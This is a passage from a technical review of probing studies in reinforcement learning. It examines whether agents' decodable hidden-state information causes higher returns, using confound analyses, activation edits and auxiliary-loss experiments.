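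Allchin's held-out test already includes 765 runs, five on each of 153 automata, and the released data includes probe results for each checkpoint. For every run, a researcher could subtract the average return and average recovery for its automaton, then correlate what remains. This would remove the differences in task difficulty that the correlation of 0.64 includes. Automata where all five seeds failed in the same way would contribute little, but a researcher could still detect a fairly small relationship using the rest. Allchin's preprint doesn't report this analysis.

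## What else could make decodability and return rise together?

Return and decodability can rise together even if the agent never uses the information the probe decodes. More training, a change in the histories the agent produces, or a training objective that requires more than good actions could raise both. A flawed probe or differences in task difficulty can add to the correlation. Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but no published study appears to control for all of them at once.

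### Training time

A hypothetical agent has returns of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 at five successive checkpoints, in arbitrary units, and decodability of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The two series have a correlation of 0.97. From one checkpoint to the next, however, return rises by 1, 2, 1 and 2, while decodability rises by 2, 1, 2 and 1. These changes have a correlation of −1, because return rises less whenever decodability rises more. The correlation of 0.97 reflects only the upward trend in both series.

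Comparing changes instead of levels removes a steady trend, but it can hide a real connection. An agent has to remember the T-Maze cue before it can use it to increase its return, so decodability may rise a checkpoint or more ahead of return. In the example, each change in decodability exactly matches both the next and the previous change in return, so these series can't show which quantity leads, though longer and less regular series could.

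Taking more checkpoints from the same runs helps less than it seems to. Lambrechts and colleagues trained 20 networks in each environment. Suppose they had measured each one 50 times, for 1,000 pairs of values. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of just 0.06 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a run that scores above average at one will probably do so at the next. If each measure had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, even without any trend, the effective number of observations per run would be only

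$$50 \times \frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 5.$$

The 20 runs together would then be worth about 105 observations, and a correlation would need to reach 0.19 to be statistically significant. A test of whether the runs that perform better also encode more has only 20 observations, one per run, however many checkpoints each run has, so the correlation would have to reach about 0.44.

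A simple test would pair each run's return curve with the information curve of a different run. Twenty runs give 380 mismatched pairs. If these correlate as strongly as the true pairs, the correlation comes from a trend that all the runs share. Lambrechts and colleagues report only correlations that pool the checkpoints, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown. A shared trend can't explain everything they found, though, because information about irrelevant variables fell over the same training, and network types with higher returns also had more information after equal amounts of training.

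Allchin's comparison of two algorithms and two credit schemes also holds the amount of training fixed. The values below are averages over five seeds.

| Training method | Parity: normalised return | Parity: probe gap | Divide by 3: normalised return | Divide by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal credit for all actions | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, less credit for earlier actions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
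| PPO, equal credit for all actions | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, less credit for earlier actions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On the divide-by-3 task, the four methods rank in the same order by decodability and by return. Unrelated rankings of four methods would match by chance once in 24 times, so this is only modest evidence that the two measures are related. Training time can't explain the match, but the algorithm could. PPO may separately improve the agent's choice of actions and its encoding of the state.

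Hundreds of training updates can also fail to raise either decodability or return. Allchin trained a Qwen2.5 language model with PPO on an 8-digit divide-by-5 task, in three runs of 300 iterations. Return never showed an upward trend. It ended at 0.53 of the maximum in two runs, close to its value after the first iteration, and at 0.27 in the third. The probes ended 0.30 to 0.43 above chance, roughly where they had been before training.

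### Changing histories

A better agent produces different histories, and these can raise decodability even if its memory hasn't improved. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the belief:

$$I(h;b) \leq H(b).$$

In the T-Maze, this limit is 1 bit for an agent that never leaves the starting square, where only the layout can vary, and 6.67 bits for one that walks the whole corridor.

Lambrechts and colleagues stop an episode in this maze after 150 steps, so an agent that bumps into a wall at every step gets a return of about −4.8, while one that walks to the junction and guesses gets 0.71. A network that learned only to walk right would therefore raise its return by about 5.5, and its mutual information could rise well above 1 bit, without remembering the cue any better.

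The hidden state could contain much of that information even if the agent has barely learned to keep track of its moves. If an agent walks straight down the corridor, its position is the number of steps it has taken. Even an untrained network's activations can drift for a while after an input, and the drift would reveal the step number. An agent that wanders back and forth has to keep track of its moves, because the same step number can correspond to many positions.

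The remedy is to test every checkpoint on histories that don't depend on what the agent has learned. Lambrechts and colleagues did this for the GRU by replacing from 0% to 100% of its actions with exploratory ones, in steps of 20 percentage points. With every action replaced, the mix of histories is the same at the start and end of training, and so is the belief's entropy. The mutual information still rose during training at every level of replacement, although it was lower when the histories were more random. Changes in the histories therefore can't account for the whole increase.

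This test covers only one of the five network types, because the others would have taken too much computation. The replacement actions in the T-Maze also move right half the time, so they take the agent down the corridor fairly reliably. During training, one action in five was exploratory, so the network was trained on some unusual histories. Lambrechts and colleagues think this helps explain why its encoding carried over to random histories.

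Allchin made a similar check on the 153 random automata, using probes trained and tested on random play. Of the 106 automata that counted as perception gaps on the agents' own histories, 102 still did. Ten others now also counted, because their agents' narrower histories had made the state look more decodable than it was. The rule that permutation automata have perception gaps held for 93 of the 103 permutation automata, or 90%, up from 83%.

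Fourteen automata therefore changed category, and the preprint doesn't report their returns. The correlation between high return and state recovery was 0.64 on the agents' own histories. On random play, it could be anywhere between 0.32 and 0.78, depending on the returns of those 14 automata. So some of the correlation might depend on the agents' own histories, but at least half of it remains on random play.

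Individual tasks can change much more. On the divide-by-5 task, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agents' own histories to 0.26 on random play. The agents reached nearly all the states (at least 93% on average across the automata), but they could still have spent much more time in some than in others, which would let a probe do well by learning a few common situations. The agents may also track the state less accurately on histories unlike their own, in which case the lower score would underestimate what they encode when they choose the actions.

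### The training objective

The best T-Maze agents that Lambrechts and colleagues trained held about 6.5 bits of information, although choosing the turn requires only one. They probably held the rest because they had to estimate values that depend on position. As those estimates improve, return and total information can rise together, even though the agents don't use the extra information to choose the turn.

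Changing the discount factor would be a good test of whether networks encode position because they estimate values. At a discount factor of 0.98, the value of a position rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. A network that ignored position and always predicted the average value would have a mean squared error of about 0.55. At 0.999, values range only from 3.80 to 4, and the error would be about 0.003. The best actions and the one bit that the agent must remember are the same in both cases. If value estimation is what makes networks encode position, information about position should fall sharply at 0.999, while information about the cue should stay the same.

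With a higher discount factor, detours would barely lower the discounted return, so the agent would have less reason to walk straight to the junction. The comparison would then have to include only agents that still did. Lambrechts and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 in all their T-Mazes.

Allchin's parity task unintentionally comes close to this test. Until the last symbol, a perfect player is equally likely to win from an odd or an even count, so accurate value estimates don't require the state, but a good final choice does. Agents trained with PPO still encoded part of the state, with average probe gaps of 0.13 and 0.20. This suggests that learning to act can produce some encoding by itself. The evidence is imperfect because an imperfect agent's chances of winning can differ between odd and even counts near the end of an episode, and because the probe gaps varied a lot between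 seeds.

Networks can also learn to encode the hidden state without learning to control anything. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the Memory Maze, a set of randomly generated mazes that the agent sees only from its own viewpoint. The agent is repeatedly told to find an object of a particular colour, so it benefits from remembering where the objects are and how the rooms connect.

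One set of experiments trained world models, networks that learn to predict what the agent will see, on data from a scripted planner that walked to random points in the maze. A probe then predicted which squares of the maze were walls. In the smaller mazes, it correctly classified 94.0% of squares with the best world model and 84.1% with a network that had no memory. The world models never had to choose an action, so they must have learned to remember the walls from prediction alone.

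An agent with a world model, such as Dreamer, can therefore have a decodable state for reasons unrelated to its return. In the smallest mazes, Dreamer's best version found an average of 33.2 objects per episode, compared with 23.4 for IMPALA, which has no world model. In the largest mazes, Dreamer found only 5.6 and IMPALA found 17.7. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that IMPALA retains useful information for longer because it can ignore the rest, while Dreamer stores as much as it can. They didn't probe IMPALA, so we don't know whether it encoded less than Dreamer in the largest mazes.

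### The probe

A probe can detect differences between memory states even when those differences barely affect the agent's output layer. In the T-Maze without random moves, an agent that always takes its highest-valued action can produce only two episodes. Held-out episodes are then exact copies of the training episodes, so testing the probe on them can't reveal overfitting. If the agent walks straight to the junction, the two episodes contain at most 102 different memory states. A linear probe that reads 128 activations can normally split up to 129 points into any two groups, so it could get a perfect score even on random labels.

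Agents that sample their actions from probabilities set by the network usually become more consistent as they learn. Their later histories repeat more often, so the same number of episodes gives the probe more examples of each situation. The probe's accuracy could therefore rise along with return even if the memory state held no more information than before.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for memorisation called a control task. They probed language models for properties such as a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

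In the T-Maze, a researcher could give each of the 102 states a random label. If a probe scored 1.00 on both the layout and the random labels, its selectivity would be zero. The memory states would still differ between layouts, but the score would be only weak evidence that the network stores the layout in an organised way. If the probe scored only 0.60 on the random labels, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation of its layout score. Allchin reports selectivity of 0.26 to 0.59 for the three language-model runs on the divide-by-5 task, so memorisation probably doesn't explain those scores.

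Another useful baseline is a probe that reads the current observation instead of the memory state. In the T-Maze, the cue is visible on only one of the 51 squares, so this probe would identify the layout with an accuracy of about 0.51 over a straight walk. Accuracy well above that must come from memory. The baseline is higher in environments where the current observation reveals much more.

The Memory Maze shows how much baselines matter. The table gives the percentage of squares the probe classified correctly in the second half of each recording, after the scripted planner had explored. Recovery uses the constant guess as its baseline.

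| Representation | 9×9 maze: accuracy | 9×9 maze: recovery | 15×15 maze: accuracy | 15×15 maze: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Network without memory | 84.1% | 0.17 | 78.7% | 0.02 |
| Best world model | 94.0% | 0.69 | 80.5% | 0.10 |
| Network trained to report the walls | 99.7% | 0.98 | 88.5% | 0.47 |

The constant guess does well because most squares are the same in every maze. In the larger mazes, the probe's accuracy of 80.5% represents only a tenth of the possible improvement over that guess.

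Pasukonis and colleagues also probed an untrained world model in the smaller mazes. The probe's accuracy was only marginally better than the 80.8% achieved by a constant guess. They needed this check because their probe was a fairly large network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Linear probes had performed poorly, partly because the probe has to combine the memory state with the agent's position to draw a map. Adding layers improved accuracy up to four layers, and hardly at all after that.

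Untrained networks did much better on the simulated mouse task, probably because it requires only a trace of recent odours and rewards, which a random network retains for a while. Mapping a maze requires combining hundreds of images.

The untrained baseline can't show whether the trained network or the probe built the map. Training could teach a network to store a long record of what it has seen without organising it into a map, and a four-layer probe might then assemble the map itself. Probing the untrained network would still fail, because it doesn't keep such a record, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the trained network had made the map. Pasukonis and colleagues show that the information is in the trained network's memory, but not how far the network has combined it.

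For a language model, the baseline is the same model before reward training, and it can vary a lot with task length. Before that training, a linear probe on Allchin's 3-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 on the divide-by-5 task with 8 digits, where chance was 0.20, but a probe gap of only 0.09 with 24 digits. A balanced accuracy of 0.61 after reward training would therefore be no evidence of learning at 8 digits, but strong evidence at 24.

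### Task difficulty

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation that could partly come from differences in task difficulty. The agents solve a sliding puzzle in which eight tiles on a 3-by-3 grid form a picture. They see only the picture and have to work out the arrangement of the tiles from its pixels. Unlike a T-Maze, this requires vision rather than memory.

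Each episode uses one image from a pool that is fixed for the training run. A larger pool makes the picture harder to interpret without changing the rules or the possible arrangements. The agents used PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) or variants that change how the network learns from images. After training, a linear probe predicted the arrangement of the tiles from the agent's visual encoder, the part of the network that processes the image.

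Agents with more decodable encoders tended to learn faster, with a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of training steps needed to reach an 80% success rate. But larger pools both lowered probe accuracy and increased the number of steps needed. SPR is an extra training objective for predicting future representations, and VAE is one for reconstructing images.

| Method | Images in pool | Probe accuracy | Million steps to 80% success |
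|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| SAC | 5 | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| SAC with SPR | 5 | 94.3% | 3.68 |
| SAC with VAE | 5 | 78.2% | 5.30 |
| SAC with SPR | 10 | 75.5% | 10.00 (the limit) |

A larger pool also makes the probe's task harder, because it must decode the same arrangement from more pictures. Its accuracy could fall even if the encoder represented each picture equally well.

Pool size is probably not the whole explanation. The three methods with a pool of five rank in the same order on both measures, though three examples prove little. The published learning times provide a stronger argument. If probe accuracy and learning time were unrelated among agents with the same pool size, the correlation across all agents could be no larger than the square root of the share of variation in learning time that comes from pool size. In the averages that de Oliveira and colleagues report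 for 11 methods and three pool sizes, that share is about 41%, which puts the limit at 0.64. The observed correlation is stronger, so probe accuracy and learning time must also be related among agents with the same pool size, as long as the correlation covers roughly the same agents.

Those differences could still come from the methods. An extra objective that suits the puzzle badly might both slow learning and distort the encoder. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that SPR and VAE do poorly because they favour smooth changes in the representation, while moving a tile changes the picture abruptly. They trained each method five times at each pool size, so comparing those five seeds could remove the effects of method and pool size, which the overall correlation doesn't separate out.

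Training time is an unlikely explanation here. De Oliveira and colleagues stopped a run once the agent had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row, so the agents that learned fastest had the least training, yet their encoders tended to be the most decodable.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided differences in task difficulty by comparing every method on the same nine Atari games. They trained visual encoders on recorded play without showing them the rewards. Then they froze the encoders and used linear probes to predict whether a reward occurred in a given state and which action an expert would take. They also measured how well reinforcement learning agents performed with the same encoders.

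Encoders with better reward predictions led to better agents, and the rank correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The probing used the same recorded frames for every encoder and didn't depend on how long an agent had trained or what it did. Training time, changing histories and task difficulty are therefore much less plausible explanations for this result than for a correlation across checkpoints.

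It is less informative about hidden state. The encoders took in four recent frames at a time, so the probes didn't test long-term memory. Predicting reward is also close to estimating value, which the agent has to learn anyway. An encoder that makes reward easy to predict should therefore help the agent, even if it represents the rest of the game poorly.

The choice of variable to probe matters. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of five combinations of network and objective, the scores for predicting reward and for predicting the expert's action had a rank correlation of only −0.2. The encoder with the second-best reward score had the worst action score. Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier studies probed encoders for the true state, such as object locations, without showing that the scores correlated with reinforcement learning performance.

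### What the controls leave open

Changing histories are the best-tested explanation, but it looks weak because mutual information still rose on random play and nearly all of the perception gaps remained. Training time alone also looks weak, because long training sometimes left decodability unchanged, but we would need the mismatched-pairs test to measure its contribution. Baselines make a pure probe artefact unlikely in the Memory Maze, but it remains possible in studies without them.

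The training objective and task difficulty are much harder to rule out. No published study compares T-Maze agents that differ only in how much their value estimates depend on position. Differences in difficulty affect the correlations from both the sliding puzzles and the random automata, and neither study reports the comparison between seeds that would remove those differences.

One experiment could address most of these alternatives. A researcher could train 30 agents with different seeds at each of two discount factors, in a T-Maze long enough for some of them to fail. She could then test the agents and untrained copies of them on the same random histories, using one probe for the cue and another for position. If cue decodability correlated with return at both discount factors, but position decodability correlated with return only at the lower one, value estimation would probably be why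 position decodability and return rise together.

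## Does changing what an agent encodes change its return?

Even if cue decodability and return stayed correlated under all of those controls, an unmeasured factor could still be raising both. A more direct test is to change what an agent encodes and see whether its behaviour changes. In the T-Maze, for example, a researcher could wait until a perfect agent reaches the junction, then alter its memory state to represent the opposite cue. If the agent relies on the stored cue, it will turn the wrong way and its return will fall from 1.46 to −0.04. If it still turns correctly, either it doesn't use the information the probe found, or the edit missed the part it does use.

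Editing a trained agent in this way tests whether its current actions depend on the decoded information. A researcher can also train a new agent to encode more of the hidden state and compare its return with an ordinary agent's. This tests the effect on return more directly, but the extra training also changes many other things about the agent.

### How an edit works

A linear probe scores class $k$ by the weighted sum $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the vector of activations. The simplest edit adds the weights $w_k$ to the activations:

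$$g' = g + w_k.$$

Adding the probe's weight vector $w_k$ to the agent's activations always raises the probe's score for class $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. But the agent's later layers may use the activations quite differently from the probe, so the agent's behaviour may not change at all.

Any large enough disturbance might change what an agent does, so researchers compare the edit with a random vector of the same length. With 32 activations, a random vector typically changes the probe's score only about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18%, as much as the edit does, and it's as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

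### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's hidden state to test whether the agent acts on the plans that their probes decode. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the longer route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

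In 200 of the levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in another 200 it was about a box's route. The table gives average success rates for five trained probes and five sets of random directions.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
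| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions did much better than random directions at every layer, but the success rates for random directions varied widely. For the agent's path at the third layer, those rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. At least one of the five rates must have been about 70% or higher to produce that spread, so some random directions apparently kept the agent off the short route most of the time. The box edits at the third layer are more convincing because random directions almost never worked there.

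In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they edited only the squares of the short route and the first step of the long one, but the plan decoded after four steps had also switched to the longer route. So the agent probably formed a new plan in response to the edit, rather than just making one different move.

These edits made the agent's play worse, since the longer route wastes steps. They show that behaviour depends on the encoded plan, but not that an agent with a better plan would get a higher return. Bush and colleagues also tried edits that encouraged optimal play in levels the agent can't normally solve, and report that these too influenced its behaviour as expected. This is closer to a test of return, although the researchers supplied the solution. Since a Sokoban agent sees the whole board, none of these edits changed what it encodes about hidden state.

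### Editing the state of an automaton

Allchin edited the encoding of hidden state in agents trained to control hidden automata. Each edit moved an agent's activations along the direction that the probe associates with a different state of the automaton. The automaton's rule determines which symbol the agent should prefer in that state, and Allchin counted how often the agent's preferred symbol changed to match.

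In seven agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. Allchin also tested five seeds trained on reward alone, on the task where the string must end in 101. In these, the edits worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. Three of the five seeds were above the random level.

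The state was easy to decode on that task, with a probe gap of 0.65, so a probe can score well even when the agent's actions barely respond to the decoded state. The preprint doesn't pair each seed's rate with its return, which leaves it unclear whether the three responsive seeds also earned more. The difference between the two groups might also be due more to the task than to the training, because all the reward-only figures come from a single task.

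An edit that doesn't change return is only weak evidence that the agent ignores the state. Suppose a T-Maze agent stores the cue in two units, but its output layer reads only the first. If the second unit is less noisy, the probe will rely mostly on it, so an edit along the probe's direction will mostly change the second unit. The agent will still turn correctly because the edit barely changed the first.

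A successful edit can also mislead, because an agent might choose its turn as soon as it sees the cue and remember only the choice. A probe trained to predict the cue would then decode the stored choice instead, and reversing that choice would reverse the turn. Distinguishing a memory of the environment from a memory of a decision requires a task in which the same state calls for different actions at different times. The string task meets this requirement because the right symbol depends on how many symbols are left.

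None of the automaton edits tested whether better information would raise return. Such a test would have to correct errors in an agent's memory. For example, a T-Maze agent that walks straight to the junction but has lost the cue earns 0.71. If writing the true cue into its memory raised its return to 1.46, missing information would have been its only problem. If its return stayed at 0.71, it would have a planning gap.

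*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a correction of this kind in agents built on language models, made by changing their input instead of their activations. In cases where the agents had neglected something they observed, adding a description of the true state to the interaction history corrected the probed belief and raised the agents' success rate. This held both for agents trained on examples and for agents trained by reinforcement learning. But a written description could guide the next action without going through the activations that the probe reads, so the corrected belief may not have caused the improvement.

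### Training an agent to predict the state

An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective added to the reward objective:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{state}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{state}}$ measures the error in predicting the true hidden state from the agent's activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much this error counts. The method needs the true state during training, so it's mainly useful for research in simulators.

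Allchin added a loss of this kind to PPO agents trained on divisibility tasks with six different divisors. The results are averages over five seeds, and the last column is calculated from the published ratios between the two kinds of agent.

| Divisor | Normalised return, reward only | Change in return with the state loss | Probe gap, reward only | Change in probe gap with the state loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
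| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.26 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.24 | +0.22 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.30 | +0.19 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.33 | +0.27 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.19 | +0.42 |

With the extra loss, agents reached at least 0.96 of the best return for every divisor up to 9, and 0.89 for 11. The return improved most on the tasks where the probe gap improved most, and the correlation between the two changes is 0.90. But there are only six tasks, and both changes can only be large where training on reward alone had left room for improvement. Agents for divisor 2 already had nearly the maximum return, so their change of −0.01 isn't evidence that the state is useless there.

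Changing the reward can also change what an agent encodes. In a separate experiment, Allchin added to each step's reward roughly the change that step made in the agent's best achievable chance of winning. The training objective didn't include predicting the state, but the probe gap still reached 0.30 on the parity task and 0.35 on the divide-by-3 task, almost the same as the 0.28 and 0.36 reached with the state-prediction loss. Better feedback about actions can evidently teach an agent the state as a by-product, although this reward is itself calculated from the true state.

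### Better observations and a better memory

In another experiment on the divide-by-5 task, Allchin gave the agent a "hold" symbol that leaves the remainder unchanged, so once the agent reaches a remainder of 0, it can stay there on the steps it controls.

In another setup, the agent saw an extra symbol at every step, which identified the true remainder with probability 0.10 and was otherwise random. Some of these agents also had an auxiliary loss for predicting the symbol before it appeared. Unlike the state-prediction loss, this one needs no access to the true state.

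| Version of the task | Seeds | Normalised return | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Hold symbol | 3 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Extra symbol always random, with prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Extra symbol informative, no prediction loss | 5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbol informative, with prediction loss | 5 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement in return came from the informative symbol in the observations. It added between 0.18 and 0.40, depending on the baseline. The standard task gave a return of 0.50 with these three seeds but 0.72 with five seeds in the earlier experiment. Adding the prediction loss raised return by only another 0.03, less than the standard deviation between seeds, while the probe gap rose by 0.09.

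It's surprising that the observations helped so much. If there is one possible symbol for each remainder, each extra symbol carries only about 0.03 bits about the current remainder. An agent that counts perfectly would learn nothing from the extra symbols, because the digits it has already seen determine the remainder. They probably helped during training by giving the network a weak signal to start from before it could count.

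The prediction loss raised the return more on long episodes. Among agents trained on episodes of 4 to 32 symbols, those trained without the loss had a return of 0.61 on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, and those trained with it had a return of 0.80. Small counting errors probably do little harm in a short episode but accumulate in a long one, so a more accurate encoding can raise the return a lot in unfamiliar conditions even when it adds almost nothing in training.

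Three versions of the task ended with returns between 0.89 and 0.93, but their probe gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. The hold version isn't strictly comparable with the other two because its agents can keep the remainder at 0 for much of an episode, which raises the majority-class baseline and leaves less room for a gap. Still, the hold symbol made the task easier to control and nearly doubled return, while raising the probe gap much less than the informative symbol did.

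### When better beliefs bring better returns

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many variants of a task so that it can adapt to a new variant within an episode. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained only on reward with agents that also learn to predict their next observation and reward. Both have a recurrent network followed by a narrow bottleneck layer, and the policy receives only the bottleneck's output. In the predictive agents, the prediction loss alone trains everything up to the bottleneck, and reward trains only the policy.

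Kuo and colleagues chose tasks for which they could calculate the exact belief and the best possible return. They trained one network to predict the belief from the agent's activations, which tests whether the belief is decodable, and another to predict the activations from the belief, which tests whether the agent's representation is compact. A T-Maze agent that remembered the belief along with every wall it had bumped into would do well on the first test but badly on the second.

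In the Tiger task, one door hides a tiger (reward −100) and the other a treasure (+10). Before choosing a door, the agent can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. In the harder versions, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step. In the cart task, the agent must move to a hidden goal at one of two positions, using noisy readings of the distance. The errors below come from the bottleneck and are in hundredths, and lower is better.

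| Task | Agents with near-optimal return | Belief from activations: reward only | Belief from activations: predictive | Activations from belief: reward only | Activations from belief: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Both | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Tiger, listening 80% accurate | Both | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, listening 80% accurate | Both | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
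| Cart | Both | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |
| Oracle bandit | Predictive only | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

On the first four tasks, the agents trained only on reward had less compact representations but earned about as much. In the two Tiger tasks, the belief was at least as easy to decode from them. They had kept extra detail without losing information, and that detail does not lower return if the policy ignores it.

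The compactness errors may not be comparable between networks, because they are squared errors in each network's own activations. A network with smaller activations could have a lower error without being more compact, unless the activations are rescaled first.

Kuo and colleagues also reconstructed activations from the exact belief, fed them to the policy, and measured how far its return fell short of an optimal agent's. On three bandit tasks with changing odds, the shortfall was similarly small for both kinds of agent. The policies trained only on reward could therefore act well on the belief alone, and whatever else those agents had stored made little difference to their return.

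In the oracle bandit, the agent chooses six times among eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 each time, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays very little, but the amount identifies the best arm. For example, a payment of 0.3 means the third arm is best. The agents trained only on reward learned to choose the oracle first but didn't consistently choose the arm it identified.

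The belief was hard to decode from the bottleneck of these agents, with an error of 6.45, but much easier from their recurrent layer, where the average error was 0.51. So the belief was usually in memory but didn't reach the policy in a usable form. Turning a stored number such as 0.3 into a preference for one arm out of ten takes further computation. Probing only the recurrent layer would have missed this problem.

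The prediction loss trains exactly that computation, because predicting the reward from each arm requires knowing which arm the oracle identified. Once the network can do this, the policy has little left to learn. The higher return may come from predicting each arm's reward in advance, rather than from having a belief as such.

The predictive agents were also the only ones to approach the best return on the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moves and listening is only 70% accurate. Their compactness error was 2.3, against 7.1 for agents trained only on reward. The contrast was almost the same in the 80% version, where the returns were equal, so the size of the improvement in compactness error doesn't predict the size of the improvement in return.

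Kuo and colleagues argue that better representations also improve generalisation. They trained agents on the hardest Tiger task, then tested them on a version in which listening is 80% accurate. The predictive agents had an average return of −15.9, and the others had −25.6. But the predictive agents were already better at the task they had trained on, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they did better because of a more general representation or a better policy.

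### What else an auxiliary loss changes

An auxiliary loss changes the gradients, which determine how a network's weights are updated. Those weights produce many features besides the one the loss targets, so any of them could be responsible for a higher return.

*Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) shows how broad these effects can be. Zahorodnii trained recurrent networks on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The networks predicted the bird's next distance readings, which were its only sensory input. For some networks, he added a loss for predicting the bird's height, speed and angle with a linear probe. There was no reward, and an existing policy chose the actions.

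The extra loss made the three targeted features easier to decode. It also made other features easier to decode than in an untrained network, whereas training without the loss did not. Networks trained with the loss predicted their next input about as well as networks twice their size trained without it. Their training was also more stable. Among networks with 256 units, 62.5% of those with the loss reached the end of training without breaking down, compared with 10% of those without it. If a reinforcement learning agent benefited in the same way, its return could rise because training had become more stable, even if its policy ignored the targeted features.

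Allchin's results are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that any extra loss would help. Return on the divide-by-5 task stayed at 0.50 when the agent was trained to predict an extra symbol that was always random. A loss for predicting the ordinary symbol at the current step did not raise return on the parity and divide-by-3 tasks, and sometimes lowered it. The edits also show that agents trained to predict the state act on it. But neither of the two ineffective losses required the network to count, so learning to count could have improved its memory in some general way that the probe doesn't measure.

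A better control would be an equally demanding loss that is irrelevant to the reward. On the divide-by-5 task, a researcher could train one group of agents to predict the remainder after division by 5 and another to predict it after division by 7. Both groups would have to keep a running count of the same digits. If their returns rose equally, the benefit would come from learning to count or from more stable training, not from encoding the state that matters for reward.

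She could also remove the state from the finished agents. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the edit

$$g' = g - \frac{w \cdot g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

sets the probe's reading to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ alone. With five remainders, she would have to remove several directions, and then retrain the probe to check that no other copy remained. If the encoded state is what raised the return, removing it should lower the return from about 0.98 to 0.72 or below, while removing the same number of random directions should do much less damage.
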